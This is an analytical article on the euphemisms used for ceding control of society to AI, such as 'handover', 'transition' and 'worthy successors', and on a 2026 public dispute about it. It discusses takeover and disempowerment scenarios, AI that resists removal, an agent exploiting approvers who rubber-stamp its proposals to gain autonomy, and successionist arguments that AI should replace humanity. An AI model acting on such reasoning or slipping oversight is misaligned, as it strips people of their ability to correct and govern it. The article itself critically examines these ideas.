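# Euphemisms for ceding control to AI systems

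## What euphemism is and what ceding control to AI means

A euphemism is a mild or pleasant expression used in place of one that would sound harsher. People who discuss giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems lasting authority over human affairs use many euphemisms, including "handoff", "transition", "merging with machines", "worthy successors" and "mind children". Other terms liken the limits that people place on AI systems to cages, chains or slavery, so that removing the limits sounds like liberation. Opponents of giving AI such authority also use loaded words, such as "surrender".

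### Mild, harsh and plain words

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such expressions comes from the linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge, whose *Forbidden Words* (2006) compares euphemisms with dysphemisms and plain terms. A dysphemism is a harsh expression chosen over a neutral or mild one, often to disparage somebody and sometimes just to vent. A plain term is direct and neutral, and Allan and Burridge coined the word "orthophemism" for it, from the Greek for straight or proper. "Died" is plain, "passed away" is a euphemism and "croaked" is usually a dysphemism.

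A word's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotations are the associations and attitudes it carries. Allan and Burridge illustrate the difference with words for dogs. "Cur", "mutt", "hound" and "dog" all denote the same animal, but "cur" and "mutt" carry contempt, "hound" suggests something noble, and "dog" is the plain term because it suggests nothing in particular. Allan (2012), in *X-phemism and creativity*, describes the contrast in terms of focus: a dysphemism draws attention to whatever might offend, while a euphemism draws attention away from it.

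Context can move a word from one group to another. Hospital staff who say among themselves that a patient croaked may find some rough comfort in the word, but a doctor who said it to the family would be cruel. When there is no context, Allan and Burridge label words by convention, meaning roughly what a polite person would say to a casual acquaintance on a formal occasion. The conventions for talking about AI authority are not as settled. Someone who expects AI systems to govern well may consider "stewardship" the plain term and "loss of control" the slanted one.

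Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, is a November 2026 Axios news story about a dispute among the heads of AI companies. It uses both harsh and mild wording. The headline describes the dispute as a clash over "surrendering human free will", while the summary beneath it asks whether humans should "willingly step aside". Someone who read only the headline would come away with a different idea of the dispute from someone who read only the summary.

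### Four ways a mild word works

Some euphemisms change only the attitude a speaker conveys. "Passed away" is gentler than "died", but the hearer still learns that the person is dead. Others change how much the hearer learns, and these deserve more attention when power is at stake. Four techniques recur in talk about AI, and they are easier to recognise first in unrelated examples.

The simplest kind of euphemism swaps a specific word for a vaguer one. Allan (2016), in *Pragmatics in language change and lexical creativity*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who spoke of "prething" and "postthing", where "thing" meant the 1972 Watergate break-in that led to his resignation. Burridge (2012), in *Euphemism and Language Change*, lists this substitution among the favourites of speakers who want to hide something.

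A borrowed metaphor works differently because it adds a suggestion. "Passed away" presents death as a journey, and Burridge notes that this image offers consolation. Travellers arrive somewhere, so the speaker can suggest that something comes after death without having to argue for it.

Some nouns also let a speaker leave out who did what. Allan records the expression "wardrobe malfunction", used after the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast at the 2004 Super Bowl show. Unlike the verb "expose", the noun phrase doesn't need a subject, so it can leave out Timberlake and attribute the incident to the costume.

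Finally, a word can presuppose consent. Companies that cut jobs speak of "targeted voluntary separation", which Allan remarks seems to be involuntary. A presupposition is hard to challenge because the sentence takes it for granted without asserting it. Anyone who answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the voluntary separations have begun accepts that the employees wanted to leave. To object, a listener has to interrupt the conversation and challenge the question itself.

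### Ceding control in four steps

Ceding control to AI means giving AI systems authority over decisions that people then can no longer overrule or take back. Short of that lie several arrangements in which AI systems do a great deal and people keep the last word. Suppose that a central bank brings AI into the setting of interest rates:

1. **AI does a task.** Staff ask a system for a forecast, and a committee sets the rate.
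2. **AI decides, and people hold a veto.** The system sets the rate each month unless the committee blocks it.
3. **AI decides without a veto, but people can remove it.** Nobody reviews single decisions any more. Parliament can still switch the system off and bring the committee back.
4. **AI decides, and people cannot remove it.** A treaty may forbid removal, or the system may be able to resist it. Or the economy may depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would ruin the country, whatever the law allows.

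The largest gap is between the last two steps. Up to step three, people who discover that they made a mistake can correct it.

Engineers have graded control in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation used for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Each of its five levels is named after the role the user still has. Operators and collaborators share the work and can take it back, which is step one. Consultants can comment and ask for changes, and approvers sign off on consequential actions or help when the agent gets stuck, so both are roughly at step two. Observers can only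 read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, which is step three. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that designers make about a product, and they include no level for a system that nobody can switch off.

They also worry that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this to gain more autonomy. The arrangement would then be at step three in practice, though still labelled step two.

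Even the plain term "ceding control" covers a range of degrees. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as a user cedes more control to an agent. Their table of agent types lists who is in control at each level. At the lowest level, where the AI model has no influence on what the program does next, the entry is "human". In the middle, the person decides which functions exist and the system decides which to run, when and how. At the highest level, where the agent writes and runs new code, the entry is "system". This usage is sensible for software. For a whole society, ceding some control needs to be distinguished from ceding it permanently, because a country can cede some control every day and still be able to reverse the decision.

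The phrases "let AI handle it", "delegate to AI" and "AI-run" can each describe any of the four steps. Suppose a pollster asks whether society should let AI handle more decisions, and a respondent who is thinking of route planning says yes. A campaigner later cites her answer as public support for government by AI. No one has said anything false, but the campaigner has counted her acceptance of step one as acceptance of step four.

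The same looseness can work against a speaker. After the Axios report, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he believed people should surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a report for Newsweek, read his reply as distinguishing two questions that the industry has trouble separating, whether machines should govern people and whether they should independently do more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. Amodei opposed handing over governance. His view on particular tasks was more mixed, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He thought greater agency for AI was clearly desirable in many cases of driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also wanted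 AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, which excludes step four. That leaves open whether an AI system might set an interest rate at step two or step three, under a parliament that could dismiss it, which nobody can ask clearly in terms of surrendering free will.

Ceding control is an act that may leave people disempowered, with no real influence over the direction of their society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) define disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and argue that humanity could reach this state gradually, without a sudden takeover. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The relative form is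 harder to describe honestly, because a comforting description of it can be accurate but incomplete. For example, "Everyone will be provided for" may be true of people's incomes even if they decide nothing about how their society is run.

### Five questions for any word

A reader can ask five questions to find what a word or sentence leaves unspecified: who gives up control, who receives it, who agreed, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens to people afterwards. These questions can be applied to an invented example, "Humanity transitions to AI stewardship."

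The people who would lose authority if control were ceded to AI are voters, legislators, judges, officials and owners. Some of them have much more to lose than others, and some might gain. Saying that "humanity" gives up control obscures these differences, because it describes eight billion people as if they had a single will.

The term "AI stewardship" leaves unclear who receives control. The recipient could be one system, thousands of systems, or a company that owns the systems and can change their instructions. In the last case, control has gone to the company's managers, and "AI" is the wrong name for the recipient.

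The word "transitions" presents the change either as something humanity itself does or as something that happens in due course. Either way, the sentence leaves out who agreed to the change, whether there was a vote, and who opposed it.

Calling AI systems "stewards" may wrongly imply that people can undo the transfer of control. A steward looks after property for an owner who can dismiss him, so the word suggests step three. If people could not remove the systems, they would be rulers, possibly kind ones, rather than stewards.

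Because stewards take care of things, the sentence seems to promise that people will be looked after afterwards, but it contains no commitment about income, law, personal freedom or the right to vote.

A plain version has to supply the details that the original sentence leaves out, and there is more than one way to do that. A version at step three could read, "National parliaments authorise AI systems owned by three companies to set taxes and write regulations. Any parliament can withdraw the authority by majority vote." A version at step four could read, "AI systems take over taxation, lawmaking and policing. Most people never voted on the change, and nobody can reverse it. The systems decide what people may own and do." The original sentence fits both versions, although a reader could reasonably support the first and oppose the second.

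Harsher wording is not necessarily more informative. "Humanity surrenders to its machine overlords" is no more useful than the stewardship sentence for answering the five questions. It also treats humanity as a single actor and leaves the machines unnamed, but it suggests a victorious enemy instead of a kindly caretaker. Hearers learn how the speaker feels about the decision but still cannot tell whether parliament could reverse it next year.

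### When a mild word misleads

A euphemism is misleading only if it hides something the hearer would care about. Burridge allows that all euphemism is dishonest in one sense, since no euphemism "says it how it is", but that sense is too broad to be of much use as a complaint. A dinner guest who asks for the bathroom leaves out a detail that nobody at the table wants. An employee told of a "voluntary separation" would want to know whether she had a choice, and the phrase hides that. An author who writes "stewardship" misleads nobody if the text also explains who may dismiss the steward, and how.

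Scholars disagree over whether intent belongs in the definition of euphemism. Jing-Schmidt's *Euphemism* collects several of their definitions. Cameron's describes a term used "deliberately" to soften a taboo subject, and Hughes's also includes the word "deliberately". The Oxford English Dictionary's definition requires only that the substitute have more favourable associations than a word that would designate the thing more precisely. Burridge handles the difference by dividing euphemisms by function into protective ones, which spare people offence, and what she calls underhand ones, which disguise a topic in order to deceive.

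A euphemism can leave a hearer uninformed whether or not the speaker intends it to. Allan and Burridge trace euphemism to self-censoring that may be "conscious or unconscious", and a person can pick up a soft word from colleagues and use it for years without noticing what it leaves out. The word may also ease the speaker's own conscience, a process psychologists call moral disengagement. An engineer who says "transition" because everyone in her office does has no wish to deceive anybody, but her listener still does not know whether people could take the decision back.

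## Handoff, handover and transition

People who work on AI use "handoff" in two senses. In the narrow sense, AI systems take over the research that produces new AI systems and the work of checking that those systems are safe. In the broad sense, AI systems take over the direction of society. "Handover" is more common in the broad sense, though many speakers use the two words interchangeably.

### From the laboratory to society

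Researchers at an AI company repeatedly think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment and use the results to decide what to try next. Other staff test the new model for dangerous behaviour. AI systems can take over these jobs one at a time, so people can hand over the coding and still choose the experiments. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a full handoff, AI systems would also choose the experiments, interpret the results and test their own successors.

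Handoff in the narrow sense, which an inspector could measure, has its own policy literature. *Reducing the risk*, a web page of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI models, lists a report of November 23, 2026 titled *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies: Policymakers Need Visibility Today*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the report's proposal that governments should quickly get reports on how much of the research loop AI systems now run.

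Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI Handoff" broadly, as "the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems". The definition appears in a paragraph on automated AI research, and that context narrows its meaning. On its own, the definition would also cover a parliament giving an AI system the power to tax.

Other writers use the word in both senses side by side. Under the heading "Against Handoverism", Mowshowitz begins with Apollo's warning about AI companies, then turns to the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, who had rejected the idea that AI should end up in charge of society. Further down, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" remarks that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". He is describing organisations of every kind, rather than a research loop or a government, and he thinks they prosper by giving more and more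 of themselves over to AI.

When one word covers all of this, agreement to one thing can be mistaken for agreement to another. In the Axios story on the quarrel among AI executives, Mills wrote that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should "surrender some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable because AI systems will of course hold some decision-making power, and his own coding assistant was exercising some as he wrote. Both statements fit the phrase "some decision-making power", which covers choosing a variable name as well as choosing a criminal code.

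Supporters of a handover can make the same shift in the opposite direction. Mills reports that they point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less. But the passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go. Her willingness to let a machine do a task it does better than she does doesn't show that she would let it choose the destination. Saying she has "handed over control" in both cases makes letting the machine choose the destination look like an extension of letting it drive.

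The two senses also share more than a word, because whoever trains the next AI system influences its aims. If AI systems did the training and nobody at the company understood it, people could lose the ability to correct any later system, including those that banks, armies and ministries rely on. Amodei wants a limit at roughly this point. Castro reports his warning that if AI builds successive generations of AI too autonomously, their abilities could advance faster than people can control or adapt to them. According to 凤凰网, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint.

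Apollo has a reason to use a broad term for a process inside companies, because a handoff within a company might lead to one across society. But an employee who agrees that Claude should run the experiments has not consented to the wider handoff on behalf of voters.

### A willing giver and a ready receiver

In American football, a handoff is when one player hands the ball to a team-mate. In hospitals, a handover is the briefing at the end of a shift, when a nurse tells a colleague about the patients the colleague is taking on. In both cases, one person willingly passes something to another who is ready to take it, at a moment they have both prepared for. People who know these uses may assume the same of a "handover to AI", even if the speaker hasn't said so.

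The hospital example is also reassuring because the nurse comes back the next day and her colleague answers to the same hospital. Her handover never goes beyond the third of the four steps from doing a task to holding authority that cannot be removed.

Political handovers are a closer comparison. In 1997 Britain handed Hong Kong over to China, on a date fixed years earlier by treaty. The word was accurate because there was a willing giver and a ready receiver. Hong Kong's residents, who had no vote, were neither. "Humanity hands over control to AI" puts everybody in Britain's position, but most people might be in the residents' position. The title of Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, reverses the usual grammar by making humanity the thing handed over. The essayist Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, writes that the giving would be done by "power-seeking men who think they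 know what's best for us", which is hostile but more specific than the neutral-sounding "humanity".

The least reliable part of the term "handover" may be its suggestion of a prepared moment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Nobody hands anything over in that future. Ministers still hold office and sign documents, but they can no longer judge what they sign. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe also has no ceremony or date. A public watching for a handover could miss such changes because there would be no particular day on which to object.

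### A change that nobody makes

"Handoff" implies a giver and a receiver, so a listener can ask who they are. "Transition" implies neither, so a speaker can say "the transition took place in the 2030s" without naming who gave up control or who took it. In a US presidential transition, the law provides for an election, a date, an outgoing president and an incoming one. Using the word for AI suggests a similarly orderly process without any of those arrangements.

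It is also unclear what changes in a "transition." Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. There the word refers to the arrival of a powerful technology, and a person could want that to go well while also wanting people to keep governing themselves. "After the transition" could mean after AI has become very capable or after people have stopped being in charge. A speaker who switches between these meanings can treat support for a safe arrival as support for AI rule.

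A passive verb can have the same effect as the noun. The summary of *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), an opinion article for Time, warns that key decision-making "could be transferred from humans to machines". Marshall raises the issue openly in the title, so this is hardly concealment. But the sentence leaves out who would do the transferring, so a reader who wanted to stop it would not know whom to approach.

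A more striking case is a warning by Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." The sentence makes humanity the recipient but doesn't mention who hands over the power, although AI companies are building it. Amodei also calls the period "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Young people normally come out of a rite of passage as adults with more standing, so the metaphor implies a good ending, which the essay's own warnings put in doubt.

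The word "inevitable" does the most to hide who is acting. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of spreading a story in which godlike AI is bound to come and only they can keep humanity safe from it. AI systems exist because companies decide to train them and investors decide to fund them, so a sentence that names no one describes them less accurately than it would an earthquake. If competition leaves each company unable to stop alone, a speaker can say so, and listeners can then ask whether governments could stop all of them together.

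Applied to each of these words, the five questions give the following results:

| Question | "Handoff" of AI research | "Handover" of society | "Transition" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up control? | A company's researchers and managers | "Humanity", though a few people might act for it | No one is named |
| Who receives it? | The company's own AI systems | One AI, many AIs, or the people who own them | No one is named |
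| Who agreed? | The company's management | The word implies a willing giver but no vote | The word implies no act that anyone could agree to |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, while staff understand the work and can stop it | Unstated: a nurse takes her patients back, but Britain did not take Hong Kong back | Unstated, though it sounds one-way |
| What happens to people afterwards? | Some staff supervise, others lose their work | Unstated | Unstated, though it suggests a settled state at the end |

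### The dispute of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 several writers publicly gave conflicting answers to these questions. The blogger Scott Alexander defended handover against its opponents in an essay called "Against Against Handover". He argues that government is a service, and that people may automate it as they automate other services. He also distinguishes several versions of handover, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

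The names suggest how much the word "handover" can cover. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and army officers who claimed to guard his principles later overthrew elected governments more than once. A parliament, unlike a president, has many members who can disagree. Political theorists use "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Parekh's illustration places the five along a slider from "Today: humans" to "God". A reader could be content with a night-watchman and appalled by a god, but could not express that in a debate framed as for or against handover.

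Teslo understands Alexander to favour the last version. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right aims, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said this consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He added, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy."

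Ball argued against inevitability by pointing to the labour market. He said that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years earlier, if told about today's AI, would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't rule out a slow handover. Ball conceded something similar when he said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned. He published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website on November 18. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) states that the views are his own and not necessarily his employer's.

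In early November, Altman said that people should always be in control of the future, which Free Press Journal used as a headline (*'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, 2026). On November 11, Teslo, a scientist and writer, described a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company and expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

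Teslo defines handover as humanity ceding control of its future to a godlike AI, after which people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and where most of humanity is supposed to have consented to it. She complains that concrete accounts of how this would work are hard to find. The most concrete, in her view, is in *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

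The label "handoverism" spread with Teslo's essay. It is unclear who coined it, but Teslo did not claim to have done so; she writes that people "sometimes" call the view by that name. Nine days later, Parekh called it a new word making the rounds in Silicon Valley and recommended her essay as the best introduction. He added that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had brought it to a much larger audience on November 16, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The label is used mostly by critics, and its suffix implies a doctrine, though some of the people it describes regard their view as a forecast.

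Writers also define handoverism differently. Parekh defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should," hand over its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should. Teslo's acquaintance, who expects the outcome but would prefer another, is a handoverist under Parekh's definition but perhaps not under Williams's. This ambiguity affects any count of supporters. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but "supports" could include people who merely think it better than extinction. Such a figure doesn't reflect Ball's distinction between what people expect and what they want.

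The Axios report brought the quarrel to a wider public on November 25. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic. They told her that some employees now agree that people will let superintelligent AI take charge, and "in many cases should", provided that it can be done safely. As she describes their reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take charge would be irrational or even unethical.

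Mills also described a slide, revealed in a lawsuit, on which Anthropic's "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is hard to place among the four steps. A god that rules would be at step four, but if it is in a box, its keeper can presumably decide what leaves the box and so holds the power. The slide is weak evidence of what the company wants. Zhou dates it to 2023. Mowshowitz searched for statements by Amodei that would support the Axios account, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on the company's safety policy. He doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval.

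Much of the article consists of Amodei's earlier public statements. He had told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", "we really want to turn it over". He had predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would be "ordering humans" about. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he had imagined, as one possibility among others, an economy that distributes resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Most of these remarks concern particular kinds of work, but the one about resources goes further, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

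The report presents two rivals as critics, though both had spoken before it came out. Wang had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." On November 18 he had told the New York Times more bluntly that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". Mills adds that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because they fear it feeds a public backlash. That fear gives executives a motive to choose gentler or more reassuring words, whatever they plan to build.

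Amodei answered the same day, complaining that the report had blurred the distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also dismissed his rivals' phrases about human control as "vibes-based" positioning.

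The distinction removes much of the confusion that the word "surrender" creates, but it is less helpful for tasks that are themselves acts of government. A system that decides a parole application from beginning to end completes a task and also governs somebody. Such a case would depend on whether people can change the rules the system applies and take the job away from it. Amodei's demand for "legitimate democratic processes" suggests a similar test.

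In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) replied that the demand comes too late. Lovely argues that a legitimate process would start with whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour at all, and that "No one voted for this". Lovely cites a CBS interview in which Amodei, asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, answered "I don't know about handing over" and suggested oversight or joint governance by a combination of democracies. In that exchange, the company holds the power and elected governments are the possible recipients. Debates about what humanity should hand to AI can easily overlook the prior question of what AI companies should hand to the public.

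On November 30, OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It declares that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The education technologist Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too strong, since a requirement to prove safety first could stop a company. But an evolving limit can keep rising, and "people" in the title is as vague as "humanity" in talk of handover, since it could mean voters or the executives of one company.

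Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls OpenAI's statement excellent and shares its opposition to handover, but argues that very strong forces will push towards handover as soon as superintelligence exists, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. He concludes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." The next day he wrote that he knows of only one way to avoid handover that is not at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He harshly paraphrases the companies' position as "our AIs take over the world", except for the right reasons.

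His claim would be wrong if some stable arrangement could keep people in charge of systems far more capable than they are. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed one in which people use AI to monitor AI, and trustworthy systems stay far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to hold them in check. Mowshowitz says that Barak's plan also needs a cap on the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set it.

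Mowshowitz and Williams disagree about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz found that it matched Amodei's other public statements. On December 5 Williams wrote that he did not believe it, and that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of Anthropic. He added that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with influence in AI companies, and very unpopular with the public. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence about the company, but much weaker evidence that his denial is insincere. The two writers may also mean different things by support. Amodei can oppose a handover and still be building systems that, if Mowshowitz is right, make one hard to avoid.

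### An open defence

Alexander's essay is a difficult case for anyone who calls "handover" a euphemism, because he hides very little that a hearer would care about. He names the recipient "God" and writes that it would choose the direction of humanity. The instruction he proposes includes no way to take the power back. Critics did not have to decode any of this. Zhou read the proposed instruction and answered, "I do not consent", a reply that would be unlikely if the wording had concealed what Alexander was proposing.

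Some of the five questions do remain open in the passage. People are to satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that. Zhou objects to the "we" behind it, because he sees humanity as a coalition of conflicting wills, and any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to reject it. Both objections are to Alexander's argument, and changing the wording would not answer them. For example, "We should surrender to a godlike AI" has the same unexplained "we".

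Whether "handover" is a euphemism for what he proposes depends on his claim that government is a service, so people who agree on every fact about the arrangement can still disagree about the word. When a city changes the contractor who collects its rubbish, no one looks for a harsher term than "handover". If government exists only to deliver security, prosperity and fair decisions, the word is just as plain a description of passing it to a more competent provider. Someone who believes that self-government has value apart from its results will think the word leaves out the main loss. Amodei takes that view when he puts self-determination above efficiency, and so does Zhou.

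"Service" may be the softer of the two words. A city can dismiss a contractor that fails to collect the rubbish. It could perhaps dismiss President Claude, depending on the constitution, but nobody could dismiss God. Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned is supposed to make dismissal unnecessary, which means that people would have to verify the alignment correctly before the handover, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

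The charge of euphemism applies more strongly to people who use the word without his detail. An employee who tells a colleague that "some kind of handover" is the likely outcome has not said whether the AI would be a watchman or a god, whether anyone will vote on it, or whether she hopes for it or is resigned to it. Her colleague can agree with her without either of them knowing what they have agreed about.

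## Worthy successors and mind children

People who speak of a handover usually assume that humanity will still exist afterwards. Some writers expect AI systems to replace humanity, and successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or good. Its supporters take much of their vocabulary from family life, calling AI systems children, offspring, descendants or heirs, which casts humanity as an ageing parent.

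### Where the family words come from

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the phrase "mind children" famous. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that culture would outgrow the human body. Simple organisms pass on almost everything through their genes, but people also pass on a growing stock of knowledge, kept in their heads, in libraries and in computers. People still have to maintain this knowledge, but machines do more of the work each year. Moravec wrote that human DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, because culture can then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

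In this argument, the machines are children because they carry on what people have learned. Moravec extended the comparison to upbringing, writing that the machines of his day needed "parental care", as a newborn does. But he also wrote that machines would leave the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". "Usurped" is an odd word to use of heirs, because it implies taking power without a right to it.

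Moravec updated the argument about ten years later in a second book, *Robot*. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that robots will displace people from essential roles and then, rather quickly, "could displace us from existence". He is less alarmed by this than many people are because he considers the machines "our progeny". He recommends giving them every advantage and says people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

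Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article for Scientific American. The title alludes to the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth, and Minsky answers its question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their brains part by part until they had become machines, so some of these "children" would be the original people, and he saw little sense in separating "us" from "them". Readers who find his answer comforting without knowing this may have misunderstood what he was offering.

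The economist Robin Hanson also describes AIs as descendants. He argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, because human descendants would also hold values that people today would find strange.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, prefers the term "succession". In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton's conclusion is broader than Moravec's, since he thinks power could pass either to AI or to "augmented humans".

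The fourth step is the least secure. Humans came to dominate less intelligent animals, but the cleverest people seldom rule human societies, because armies, courts and elections distribute power on grounds other than intelligence. Even if all four steps hold, they establish only who would have power. People might live on under their successors and have good reason to hate it. Patel accepted the whole argument but pointed out that succession covers a wide variety of futures.

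Sutton encourages people to feel positive about being succeeded by AI. He told Patel that people can call AIs "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements, or say "they're not us" and be horrified, and that "it's our choice." This is a problem for Moravec, who gave kinship as his reason for staying calm. If people can choose whether to regard AIs as kin, kinship can't justify that choice. They will choose according to whether they already welcome or dread AI, without learning anything about how it will behave.

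### The symposium in New York

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. He hosts a podcast, The Trajectory, where he asks guests "what's after man", according to the description of the episode *John Smart*. He also organises invitation-only meetings on the subject. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By her account, a worthy successor is an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them.

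Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, an ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should consider letting it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sums up Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species "and then step aside". Shapiro used to believe something similar and now disagrees, though he still finds the arguments compelling.

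Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the symposium, objected to the idea. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, and insisted that such an option exists. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view, and notes that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Their presence shows that Faggella can draw an influential audience, but it is weaker evidence that many of them agree with him, since Carson was there too and Faggella's own joke relies on most of the country disagreeing with him. Some guests wanted to upgrade humanity and keep some version of it going. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level"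 he was "okay with it" if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

### How far the family comparison holds

The birth of a child doesn't remove anybody. Parents and children usually share several decades, and for most of that time both are adults with the same legal rights. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's first book, the writer Brad Leithauser described the book's subject as a "prospective branching out" of the tree of life. But Moravec was predicting that the old branch would die, which doesn't have to happen when a tree grows a new one.

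Children also inherit after deaths they did not cause. Many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims, because the prospect of an inheritance would otherwise be a motive for murder. If AI systems drove humanity to extinction and then took over what it left behind, "inheritance" would be the wrong word, however impressive the systems were.

The comparison also overlooks humanity's existing heirs. A couple with a five-year-old daughter already have someone to carry on after them. In the future Moravec describes, machines take the place of that daughter or her descendants, so AI is a rival to human heirs. Calling the machines "our children" draws attention away from the children they would displace.

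Hundreds of millions of families raise the next generation of people, so even bad parents have little effect on how that generation turns out. But only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and each can give the same aims to every copy of a model. The companies also own these systems and sell the work they do, which parents may not do with a child. Minsky raised part of this problem in 1994 when he asked how many mind-children people should produce and "who should decide their attributes?"

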